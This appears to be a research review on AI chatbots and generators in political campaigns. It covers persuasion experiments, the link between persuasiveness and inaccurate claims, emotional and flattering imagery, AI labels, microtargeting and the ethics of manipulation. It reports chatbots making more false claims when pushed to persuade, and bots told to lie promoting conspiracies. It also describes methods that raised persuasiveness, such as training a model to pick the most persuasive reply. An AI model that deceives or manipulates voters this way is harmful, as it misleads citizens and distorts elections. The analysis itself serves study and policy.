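The Levers study randomly gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling was less effective. Two strategies did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens before arguing. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

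Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The expert study fits this pattern, since the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Among the human persuaders, those who relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade most, and sent only that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A campaign that OpenAI turned away could therefore build a comparably persuasive model on its own computers, if it had enough conversations to train on.

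The advertisement study is the main evidence against the idea that facts generally persuade best. Chen and colleagues reused the fact-heavy instruction from the Levers study and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations on the use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest. The attitude change may have prompted the suggestion, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced.

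Fact-heavy argument is therefore a strong method for many models, though not for all. Storytelling and moral reframing had weak results in text chats, but those chats are too different from the burglary video to show that frightening images don't persuade voters.

### Why persuasive answers contained more errors

Overall, 81% of the claims in the Levers study were accurate. The fact-heavy instruction lowered that share for the most persuasive models, including a drop from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that their most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for an average setup.

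The errors seem to be a by-product of the number of claims the bots make. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a bot that needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and use worse ones. In a further test that supports this explanation, the team told a Llama model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

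Voters are unlikely to filter out inaccurate claims. In the expert study, these claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Instructing a model to be truthful does not fully solve the problem, since chatbots in the election experiments made inaccurate claims despite such instructions (Nature Asia, 2025).

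In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory. Instructing the chatbots to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

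### Should a policy trust facts and suspect emotion?

On this evidence, a sober, well-evidenced message warrants more scrutiny than a frightening one. Request A asks for a frightening hospital script but restricts the model to figures that the campaign supplies, so a reviewer could check every claim in a few minutes. If the campaign asked instead for a calm, detailed case against the closure, with as much evidence as possible, the model would have to find dozens of claims itself and would be more likely to produce a falsehood.

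A rule allowing only approved claims would probably make an honest campaign only slightly less persuasive, unless the campaign ran out of true claims to make. In the Levers study, false claims added no detectable persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

A voter who changes her mind because of accurate, relevant evidence has been persuaded in the way most people would want, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed. But no one can weigh 37 claims in a 14-minute chat, even if all of them are true. The speed and volume that make these chatbots persuasive also make their arguments harder to examine, and a rule against emotional manipulation would not solve that problem.

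### From a survey to an election

A message persuades someone only if it reaches them and they accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both reach and acceptance in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

Getting voters to talk to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them once they do. Rand, quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), says it is difficult to get people to engage with a persuasive bot. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. If a chatbot moved those 73 by the 20 points in the immigration test, about 15 people out of 8,000 would change their answer. CBS News' *Campaign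 texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns trying to increase participation by texting voters first, sometimes to persuade them.

Ordinary advertisements can have much smaller effects outside surveys than in them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, while the immigration advertisement moved opinion on college tuition by 13.5 points in a survey. The two figures are not directly comparable, because views on college tuition are much easier to change than a vote for president. Still, if chatbots kept their advantage over advertisements and lost the same share of their effect outside the survey, they would move votes by at most about 1.5 points, which could decide a close race but not an ordinary one.

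Survey participants also usually hear from only one side, whereas in an election the other party replies, perhaps with the same model. Disclosing a bot's intent to persuade reduced its effect in an experiment on 60 British policy issues, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). This supports the texting industry's complaint that a proper disclaimer would defeat the purpose of a campaign bot.

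Changing people's attitudes does not guarantee that they will act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which fact-heavy conversations, the best kind for changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A campaign that wants supporters to turn out may therefore gain little from the method that changed attitudes most in the Levers study.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. They are probably right to doubt large effects, but a one-point shift would be difficult to spot in an election result, and campaigns rarely disclose what they wrote with AI. OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots may also have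 prevented some of the most persuasive uses.

For most campaigns, AI-written emails and leaflets replace text that staff would have written anyway, so the effect of AI is the difference in how well the two versions persuade, which may be small. AI could matter more by increasing how many messages a campaign can send. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade. This is a better reason for OpenAI's limits on volume than a fear that any single message will be irresistible.

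## What do emotional appeals and flattering images do to voters?

In two small experiments from 1998, frightening pictures and music persuaded viewers whom the same words alone did not, while cheerful ones mostly strengthened existing loyalties. Later research only partly supports these results. Candidates who look competent win more often than chance would predict. Researchers know much less about AI-made campaign pictures than about AI-written text, and most experiments on AI labels have used policy messages or news articles.

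### Affective intelligence theory

Political scientists who study emotion mostly work with affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in 2000. The three argue that emotions, working through two systems in the brain, help people decide when to rely on habit and when to think again.

The disposition system handles familiar situations. When a voter's party is doing well, she feels enthusiasm, which encourages her to take part and stick with her usual choice. The surveillance system detects threats. When something seems wrong, she becomes anxious, stops relying on habit, looks for information and is more willing to reconsider her vote.

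The theory's first evidence came from US election surveys, in which anxious voters paid more attention and relied less on party loyalty. But surveys can't show whether anxiety caused these differences. A recession, for example, might independently make a voter anxious about the president and ready to abandon him. In 2008 the political scientists Ladd and Lenz argued that the emotions people report may just rationalize preferences they already hold. Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, replied that they took too narrow a view of both the theory and the evidence.

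### Brader's two experiments

In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, the political scientist Ted Brader (2005) had already tested cause and effect more directly, by making his own advertisements. He recruited 286 adults in Massachusetts in the summer of 1998, during the state's Democratic primary for governor, and told them the study was about what people learn from television news. They watched a recorded news programme with one campaign advertisement in the break, then answered questions about the news, the candidates and the election.

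Brader used two kinds of script, each with a plain and an emotional version that had the same words. The negative script described crime, drugs and schools as bad and getting worse, and the positive script described them as good and improving. The plain versions had no music and showed local communities and government buildings. To frighten viewers, Brader added tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use to the negative script. To make them enthusiastic, he added uplifting music and warm, colourful pictures of children to the positive one.

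The table shows how much the emotional pictures and music changed the share of viewers who gave each response, in percentage points.

| Response | Cheerful version against plain | Frightening version against plain |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely intended to vote | +29 | +8, not significant |
| Kept the same preference as before | +16 | −8, not significant |
| Moved to the advertisement's sponsor | −10, not significant | +26 |
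| Remembered a related news story, about schools | −13, borderline | +21 |

As the theory predicts, the frightening version persuaded people and the cheerful one reinforced their existing choices. The frightening version also changed how people chose. Brader estimated that viewers' earlier preferences contributed 21% to their choices after the plain negative advertisement but only 2% after the frightening one, while their views of the candidates' abilities and positions counted for more.

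The cheerful version made viewers more attached to whichever candidate they already preferred, even if that was the sponsor's opponent. If the sunlit poster in Request B works the same way, it would be better at getting a candidate's own supporters to vote than at winning new ones.

These effects are large, but the estimates are rough because each experiment had fewer than 120 participants. Brader's test statistics imply a plausible range of about 10 to 42 points for the 26-point effect, and from almost nothing to 58 points for the 29-point effect. The viewers were also unusually easy to sway, because only 30% could name their choice beforehand and they could not choose by party when both candidates were Democrats. Brader warns that laboratory experiments are good for showing that a cause exists, but not how strong it is outside the laboratory.

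Pictures convey information as well as feeling. A viewer may take footage of drug use as evidence that drugs are a problem nearby. Some of the 26 points may therefore come from what the pictures implied rather than the emotion they aroused. The turning door handle in the burglary video may also have affected viewers in either way.

### What later studies confirmed

The claim that anxiety makes voters seek information has not held up well. Funck and Lau, in *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, pooled earlier studies and found weak links between emotions and information search when people reported their own searching. When researchers measured it objectively, the links with anxiety and enthusiasm disappeared. They also found little reliable support for Brader's most striking result, that emotions change whether voters rely on shortcuts or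 on evidence.

Graf, Donath and colleagues (2024), in *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from 66 publications. In experiments, neither anxiety nor enthusiasm was significantly linked to political learning, which included attention, information seeking and knowledge. Anger had a small positive correlation with learning (0.11), accounting for about 1% of the variation. This fits poorly with affective intelligence theory, which treats anxiety rather than anger as the main driver of learning. The result for anxiety is tentative, because some studies seem to be missing from the literature, and correcting for them might raise its correlation to that of anger.

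Brader's result on turnout is also in doubt, because he measured only whether people intended to vote. Phillips and Plutzer (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, matched surveys of Americans to official voting records from the 2018 midterms. People who had felt worried about politics 3 to 15 months earlier were more likely to vote. Enthusiasm had modest effects that were often not statistically significant. When Phillips and Plutzer used people's own reports of voting instead, they reached different conclusions, possibly because enthusiastic people exaggerate how often they vote. Their study measured emotions that people already had, so it doesn't show that a frightening advertisement would raise turnout.

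Real advertisements for well-known candidates persuade far fewer people than Brader's did. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones. These results are only indirect evidence about fear, because the researchers did not classify the advertisements by emotion, and an attack can be angry or mocking rather than frightening.

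Brader's later book reports that politically informed citizens are more easily manipulated by emotional appeals than less involved ones, according to the publisher's description on Chicago Reference.

### Faces and election results

A candidate's appearance can influence voters even without music or a script. Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues, in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, asked people to judge rival candidates for the US Congress from their photographs. The candidate who looked more competent had won 68.8% of the 2004 Senate races, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People needed only one second to make the judgement, and candidates who looked more competent by a wider margin tended to win by more. Judgements of other traits, such as trustworthiness, did not predict results in the same way.

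Medical Xpress' *To determine election outcomes, study says snap judgments are sufficient* (2007) reported that Todorov's laboratory later got a similar figure, about 70%, for the 2006 races for senator and governor. People don't need to know the candidates to make these judgments. Scientific American's *The body politic* describes a study in which Swiss adults unfamiliar with French politics judged who looked more competent in 57 pairs of candidates from an old French election. Swiss children aged 5 to 13 largely agreed with them.

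The link between looking competent and winning elections varies between countries. *Competence Judgments Based on Facial Appearance Are Better Predictors of American Elections* compared US races with elections to the Korean Assembly and found that perceived competence predicted the American results far better.

None of these studies proves that a candidate's appearance wins votes, because parties may recruit more impressive-looking candidates for races they expect to win, and successful politicians can afford better photographers. In *Face Value?*, Ahler, Citrin and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by randomly giving some voters ballots with candidates' photographs and others ballots without them, just before real elections. The photographs increased support for the better-looking candidates. In general elections, appearance affected only voters who knew little about politics, but in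 primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, it also affected knowledgeable voters.

### Does emotion work by displacing thought?

Brader's frightened viewers attended more to the candidates' positions and abilities than the other viewers did. This is evidence against the view, which critics of emotional advertising often assume, that it works by replacing reasoning. But the later meta-analysis found little sign that emotions change how voters decide in either direction, so the opposite claim, that fear makes people better citizens, is also uncertain. Panagopoulos and Wang (2025) note that few studies have examined reasoning and emotion together in vote choice.

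Even if fear makes voters reconsider, they may not do so fairly. The viewers Brader studied reconsidered just after seeing a one-sided advertisement, and many moved towards its sponsor. The news story they remembered better was about schools, one of the advertisement's themes.

The theory that emotional appeals and images displace thought about policy fits flattery better than fear. In Brader's study, cheerful pictures made viewers rely more on what they already believed, and a one-second judgement of a face leaves no time to consider policy. But appearance may fill a gap in what voters know rather than displace thought about policy, since in general elections it moved only the voters who knew little else.

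Surveys that ask people for their opinions may also miss some effects. Political Science Now's *Style over Substance?* describes four studies of an invented candidate, Mike Harper. In the first, researchers showed viewers advertisements with the same narration but either plain or attractive images. They measured both viewers' stated opinions and their gut feelings, and found that different factors influence each.

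### What a generator adds

A generator can make any candidate look rested and flatteringly lit in seconds. It can also produce both of Brader's sets of pictures, so a campaign could try frightening and cheerful versions of the same script in a morning. It can make unrealistic images too, such as Prabowo's cartoon.

The gains from flattering images may be smaller than the face studies suggest. Those studies compared different people, not retouched and untouched pictures of the same person. Voters may also see the candidate on television or in the street. If every campaign improved its pictures, the advantages would partly cancel out. Candidates who photograph badly or can't afford a professional photographer would gain the most.

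*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025), a review, calls research on the persuasiveness of AI-made images "very limited". One of the few comparisons with ordinary pictures comes from *PVP* (2025), a collection of 28,454 images with about 120,000 ratings. Images made with DALL-E, an OpenAI generator, matched their intended messages better than pictures from Google's image search, and raters found them slightly more persuasive. But the ratings measure how persuasive a picture seems, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and the comparison was not about candidates.

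Viewers can't be relied on to recognise AI pictures. The same review cites evidence that people perceive AI-generated faces as more real than human ones. In an experiment on deepfake videos meant to discredit a politician, implausible videos were less credible but still made the politician seem less legitimate. An obviously invented clip, such as the one of Cornyn dancing with Crockett, might therefore harm the politician shown without deceiving anyone.

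Campaigns seldom tell voters when they use AI-generated material. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used detection methods on samples of US campaign material and classified 6.1% of images and 7.6% of texts as AI-generated. These percentages are estimates because detection software makes mistakes. Almost none of the material classified as AI-generated carried a disclosure. State laws that require disclosure or prohibit some AI content made little or no difference to how much AI the researchers detected. Challengers used more of it on average than incumbents, which fits the idea that generators appeal most to campaigns with less money.

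### Do AI labels cost a candidate trust?

Labels seem to affect trust more than persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people messages about public policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label changed who people thought had written the message, but not how much the message changed their views. The difference between labelled and unlabelled messages was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of slightly under two points either way. The exception was older people, who responded less well to an AI label than to a human one.

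*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels can make accurate material seem less accurate, though they did little to reduce the persuasive effect of policy messages or people's general trust in online information. The researchers attribute part of the drop in perceived accuracy to unfamiliarity with generative AI, so it may shrink as people get used to the technology.

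News readers react similarly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews a study in which readers trusted articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even though they judged the articles accurate and fair. In another study, labels made all headlines shown with an image seem less credible, but made people less willing to share a headline only if it was political. Readers also had less trust in news outlets that used AI, especially political outlets.

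A voter might similarly blame a candidate for using AI on an honest poster. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines this kind of penalty for campaign conversations in the US and the UK. Participants named an issue, then imagined that a campaign on the other side of it had contacted them through either a person or an AI chatbot. One pair of scenarios differed mainly in whether the contact was a person or a chatbot, since both only shared information and answered questions.

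These label findings don't show what would happen with Request B, because they concern policy texts and newspapers rather than pictures of a candidate seeking votes. A direct test would show randomly chosen voters the same candidate in an ordinary photograph, a retouched one and a fully generated scene, each with and without an AI label. It would measure what voters believed had happened, how much they trusted the candidate and how they meant to vote. It would then ask the same questions some weeks later, to see whether the effects of flattering pictures fade as quickly as most chatbot persuasion does.

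## Does tailoring a message to the voter work, and is it wrong?

Campaigns can persuade more people by sending each group the message that tested best with it, but the gain varies by issue and seems to require very little personal data. In most experiments that measured people's opinions afterwards, using a generator to write a new message for each voter added little or no persuasive effect. The main moral objections to tailoring apply even if tailoring doesn't work, and several of them concern the campaign that holds the data more than the generator.

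### Three practices with one name

The word "microtargeting" covers three decisions. A campaign can choose whom to contact, for example by knocking only on the doors of people who vote irregularly. It can choose which of its finished messages each group receives. Or it can write a new message for each group or person. The first two are selection, and the third is adaptation. *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect* (Harukawa, 2021) makes a similar distinction between targeting, which means delivering a message so that only its intended audience sees it, and tailoring, which means creating a message for that audience.

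Generators mainly make adaptation cheaper, because a campaign no longer needs a writer for every version. Request C, for the forty property-tax messages, is a request for adaptation. The campaign does the selection itself when it sends each group its version.

An invented example shows when selection pays. Suppose homeowners are 60% of voters and renters are 40%. A campaign tests three property-tax messages and finds that they move opinion by these numbers of points:

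| Message | Homeowners | Renters | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bills | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Better schools | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Fairer shares | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |

If everyone must get the same message, the campaign should choose the one about schools, which moves opinion by 4.4 points on average. If it sends homeowners the message about bills and renters the one about fairness, each group moves 6 points, so tailoring adds 1.6 points.

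The gain exists only because the two groups respond best to different messages. If both responded best to the schools message, the campaign would send it to everyone without using the data. Errors in the voter file also reduce the gain. A homeowner listed as a renter moves only 2 points, and a renter listed as a homeowner moves only 1. If the file misclassifies more than about 36% of each group, the campaign would do better sending everyone the schools message.

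A generator that writes a new message for renters adds a row to the table. The new message helps only if it moves renters by more than 6 points.

### Choosing among finished messages

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested tailored political messages in a study published in 2023. According to the MIT News article *Study*, they first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income. They used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advertisement the model chose for them, the one that had done best overall, a random one, or only the basic information.

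Advertisements matched to one attribute of the voter, such as party affiliation, were 70% more effective than the best single advertisement. Adding more attributes, such as age and moral values, did not increase the benefit. The benefit varied by issue. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. When the researchers used the model to choose which issue to raise with each person, targeting did no better than one well-tested advertisement shown to everyone.

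David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control". He also pointed out that a shop learns whether a customer bought the product, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how someone voted. Real campaigns may therefore struggle to train a model as good as the one in the experiment.

Jacobs-Harukawa tested targeting during the 2020 US presidential election by selecting which of the Trump campaign's advertisements against Joe Biden to show each person. Among people who supported neither side and had not yet voted, targeting raised the share with a negative view of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share intending to vote for him by 7.1. But the comparison group saw one of five advertisements at random (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021, *Does Microtargeting Work?*). Without targeting, a competent campaign would send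 everyone its best advertisement, so these figures probably overstate what targeting adds.

A British test was less favourable to tailoring. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) surveyed people on which climate policies and arguments they preferred. They combined the most popular ones into a single message and also built a message for each person from the parts that person was expected to like. The single message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%. The tailored messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

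Support fell more among people who saw an individual message they were predicted to dislike than it rose among people who saw one they were predicted to like. Targeting may therefore be more useful for damaging a proposal than for building a majority for it.

### Having a generator write for each voter

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested tailoring directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 people in the US for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their attributes. Others read one tailored to incorrect attributes, or a generic one written without personal data. A control group read nothing.

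Averaged across the issues, correctly tailored arguments moved opinion by 4.8 points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguments tailored to incorrect attributes moved it by only 3.1 points. Messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. On sanctions against China, tailored arguments did clearly worse than the generic argument, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9.

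Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to nearly everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4's messages may have relied on wrong assumptions about what each group believes, or on a stereotype that put off members who didn't fit it.

Two other studies also found little or no clear benefit from tailoring. Argyle and colleagues ran experiments on immigration and schools, each with more than 1,800 people, enough to detect a difference of two points. Tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. This is consistent with the Levers study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added less than half a point.

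The strongest result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes, on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this data had 81% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human without it, which means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time.

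That 81% combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, although that difference could be due to chance. The data therefore raised GPT-4's odds by roughly half. This result only just reached statistical significance, with 150 debates in each condition. Human debaters got no detectable benefit from the same data.

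Two teams tailored messages to personality or values instead of demographics. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had about 2,850 people in the UK rate political advertisements. Participants found an advertisement slightly more persuasive when it suited their level of openness to experience, a trait that includes liking new things. The effect was smaller for versions rewritten by ChatGPT than for real Facebook advertisements, and not statistically significant for versions by the older GPT-3.

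Simchon and colleagues calculated that tailoring advertisements to personality could persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. They counted a person as persuaded if that person's rating of the advertisement passed the midpoint of a five-point scale, whether or not their vote changed. They defend using ratings by citing a moderate correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions.

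In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write appeals for climate action based on moral values. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority tended to prefer the appeals based on those values, but the researchers found no such pattern for care or purity. In a stricter test, 320 people each read only one appeal. They rated it more effective when it matched their political outlook, but they were not significantly more willing to donate to the politician who used it.

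### Why the results differ

The studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives and measure different outcomes.

| Study | Tailored message compared with | Outcome | Did tailoring do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Best single advertisement | Policy support | Yes, on a single issue |
| Harukawa | Random advertisement | View of Biden, voting intention | Yes, among unaligned voters |
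| Sorace and colleagues | Best single message | Policy support | Only among existing supporters |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic message | Policy support | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic message | Policy attitudes | Not clearly |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal data | Agreement after a debate | Yes, narrowly |
| Simchon and colleagues | Advertisements that fit less well | Rated persuasiveness | Slightly |
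| Matz and colleagues | Messages for other personalities or values | Mostly ratings | Often |

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion about tailoring. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, a generic argument about NATO moved opinion by 8.4 points, correctly tailored arguments by 5.6, and incorrectly tailored ones by 1.0. A campaign would have done best to ignore its data on voters and use the generic argument, but comparing only the two kinds of tailored argument would have made tailoring look very effective.

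Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, and action is a third. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Most experiments on tailoring measured only attitudes or ratings, so their results may be a poor guide to its effect on votes.

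In the petition experiments, the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among existing supporters. A campaign that wants action may therefore gain more from finding its inactive supporters than from tailoring its message to each of them.

Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring because they used simple demographics rather than rich psychological traits. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) answers that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually get this information. The reply is convincing about ordinary campaigns but leaves open whether better psychological data would help.

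For Request C, the source of the campaign's knowledge about each group probably matters more. Tappin's team had measured how thousands of people reacted to each advertisement, while GPT-4 had to guess what would work from a list of attributes. A campaign that gives a generator forty descriptions is relying on the same kind of guess. It would probably gain more by asking for several general messages, testing them, and dividing its audience once, perhaps by party. (Testing doesn't guarantee a gain from targeting either, since Sorace and colleagues also had data on people's preferences.)

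### Objections to how campaigns use data

*Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2025) sets out several objections that apply whether or not tailoring changes votes. One is that campaigns collect personal data without people's consent. People who think they are being tracked may avoid certain websites, and hackers may steal the data. In 2017, a breach at a Republican Party contractor exposed data on almost 200 million Americans, including guesses about their religion and their views on abortion.

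Defenders of tailoring can reply that parties have always kept lists of likely supporters, and that voters can agree to the use of their data, as EU rules require for targeted online political advertising. Real consent answers the objection, but nobody asks most American voters before adding details to their voter file entries. The experiments also weaken the case for collecting so much data, since all of the gain that Tappin's team found came from tailoring to a single attribute.

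Responsibility for the data lies mainly with the campaign and its suppliers. Request C contains descriptions of groups, which needn't identify anyone. The generator's maker becomes involved if a campaign uploads records about individuals or asks the model to infer what people believe. Models can infer political preferences from as little as one tweet, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024).

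Another objection is that campaigns ignore some voters. A party may send nothing to people who it thinks won't vote, or who live in a district it expects to win anyway. Those people then learn less about the election, and politicians have less reason to consider their interests.

But tailoring can also reach people whom mass campaigns neglect. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues imagine Alice, a 20-year-old who ignores political news but sees an advertisement about university funding and looks up the party behind it. Advertising in voters' own languages is another example. Six Swiss parties advertised online in German, French and Italian, according to *The direct democracy paradox* (2025). The Social Democrats ran about 400 of their 3,200 advertisements in Italian.

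The objection that tailoring excludes some voters hardly applies to a generator that only writes the text, because the campaign decides whom to contact. A generator also makes it cheaper to produce a leaflet for a small language group, so refusing all requests that name a group, as OpenAI's targeting rule largely requires, could make the neglect of such groups worse. The generator's maker would share responsibility for excluding voters if a campaign used the generator to rank them by their value to the campaign.

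Tailoring may also weaken shared debate. A mass campaign usually concentrates on a few issues, so most voters know where the parties stand and can argue about them. If voters each hear about a different issue, they have less in common to discuss, and opponents can't answer an advertisement they never see. But a voter with little time may learn more from hearing about the issue she cares about most. Targeting also lets campaigns raise subjects that are too specialised for national television, and people still get general political news elsewhere.

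The secrecy comes from how the campaign and the platform deliver the messages. A campaign could post all forty property-tax messages on its website, where journalists and opponents could compare them. No single leaflet fragments public debate, so this objection gives a generator little reason to refuse to produce one. It better supports public archives of advertisements or a company-wide limit on volume.

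### Objections to what the generator writes

A politician can use tailored messages to make promises that voters would not expect from the same person. In another of Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues' examples, a politician tells Alice, who dislikes immigrants, that he will curb immigration. He tells Bob, who is more progressive, that he will fight discrimination against immigrants at work. He tells unemployed people that he will raise monthly welfare payments, and people who want lower taxes that he will limit welfare to one year. He could keep all four promises, so he misleads people "without technically lying". Each voter may form a false idea of his priorities, and if he wins, nobody can say which policies the voters endorsed.

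The usual defence of tailoring is that canvassers have always adapted to the listener. A candidate talks to farmers about crop prices and to students about rent, and neither group expects to hear the whole manifesto. This is a good defence of changing the emphasis. But people who receive targeted messages may not know that other versions exist, whereas neighbours can compare what a canvasser told them. The defence also fails for contradictory promises, because a candidate who tells homeowners that he will cut property tax and renters that he will raise it is lying to at least one group.

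The campaign knows what it intends to do, so it is responsible for its promises. But a generator that writes all forty versions in one conversation can check them for contradictions. It can also point out when a version leaves out something its readers would need to know, such as the one-year limit on the higher welfare payments. If staff request each version in a separate conversation, the generator cannot compare them.

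The objection about exploiting known weaknesses applies most directly to the generator, because it produces the wording. In one example from Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, a party shows xenophobic voters information about high crime rates among immigrants. The information need not be true to have its full effect. They also cite reports that in 2016 the Trump campaign tried to discourage African-American voters by reminding them of Hillary Clinton's "super predators" remark. Simchon and colleagues quote a British parliamentary committee that called relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices "more invasive than obviously false information".

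A defender of tailoring could argue that any relevant message uses something the speaker knows about the listener. That justifies a leaflet on bus passes for pensioners, but not a message that uses someone's recent bereavement to frighten them. An attempt to exploit someone can be wrong even if it fails, so a defender can't excuse it by arguing that the evidence for psychological targeting is weak. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* adds that average results can hide effects on the subgroups a campaign targets.

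Telling people about the tailoring may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political advertisements in three studies, and the advertisements kept a persuasive advantage. So a label may not fix the problem when a request names a weakness and asks a generator for words to exploit it. If the campaign leaves the weakness out of its request, the responsibility lies with the campaign.

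Generators can also introduce stereotypes that the campaign didn't request. If a description says only "women over 60", the model has to guess what they care about. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) audits how naming a demographic group changes models' language and rhetoric, and recommends similar checks on political messages. A campaign can reduce the guessing by supplying survey responses from each group. Before sending the forty versions, its staff could also check whether some groups would get details of the tax plan while others would get only slogans.

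## When does persuasion become manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but most accept that a campaign can manipulate voters with true statements and can frighten them without manipulating them. Some philosophers focus on whether the audience reasons or notices the influence, and others on what the speaker is trying to do. A generator has little evidence about any of this when it receives a prompt. It can better assess the narrower question of whether the feeling a message aims to arouse fits the facts behind it.

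### Influence that bypasses reason

A common starting point is that persuasion uses a person's capacity to reason, while manipulation bypasses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a subliminal message that tells people to "Drink Coke". If such messages worked as people imagine, which they probably don't, they would change viewers' behaviour without giving them anything to reason about.

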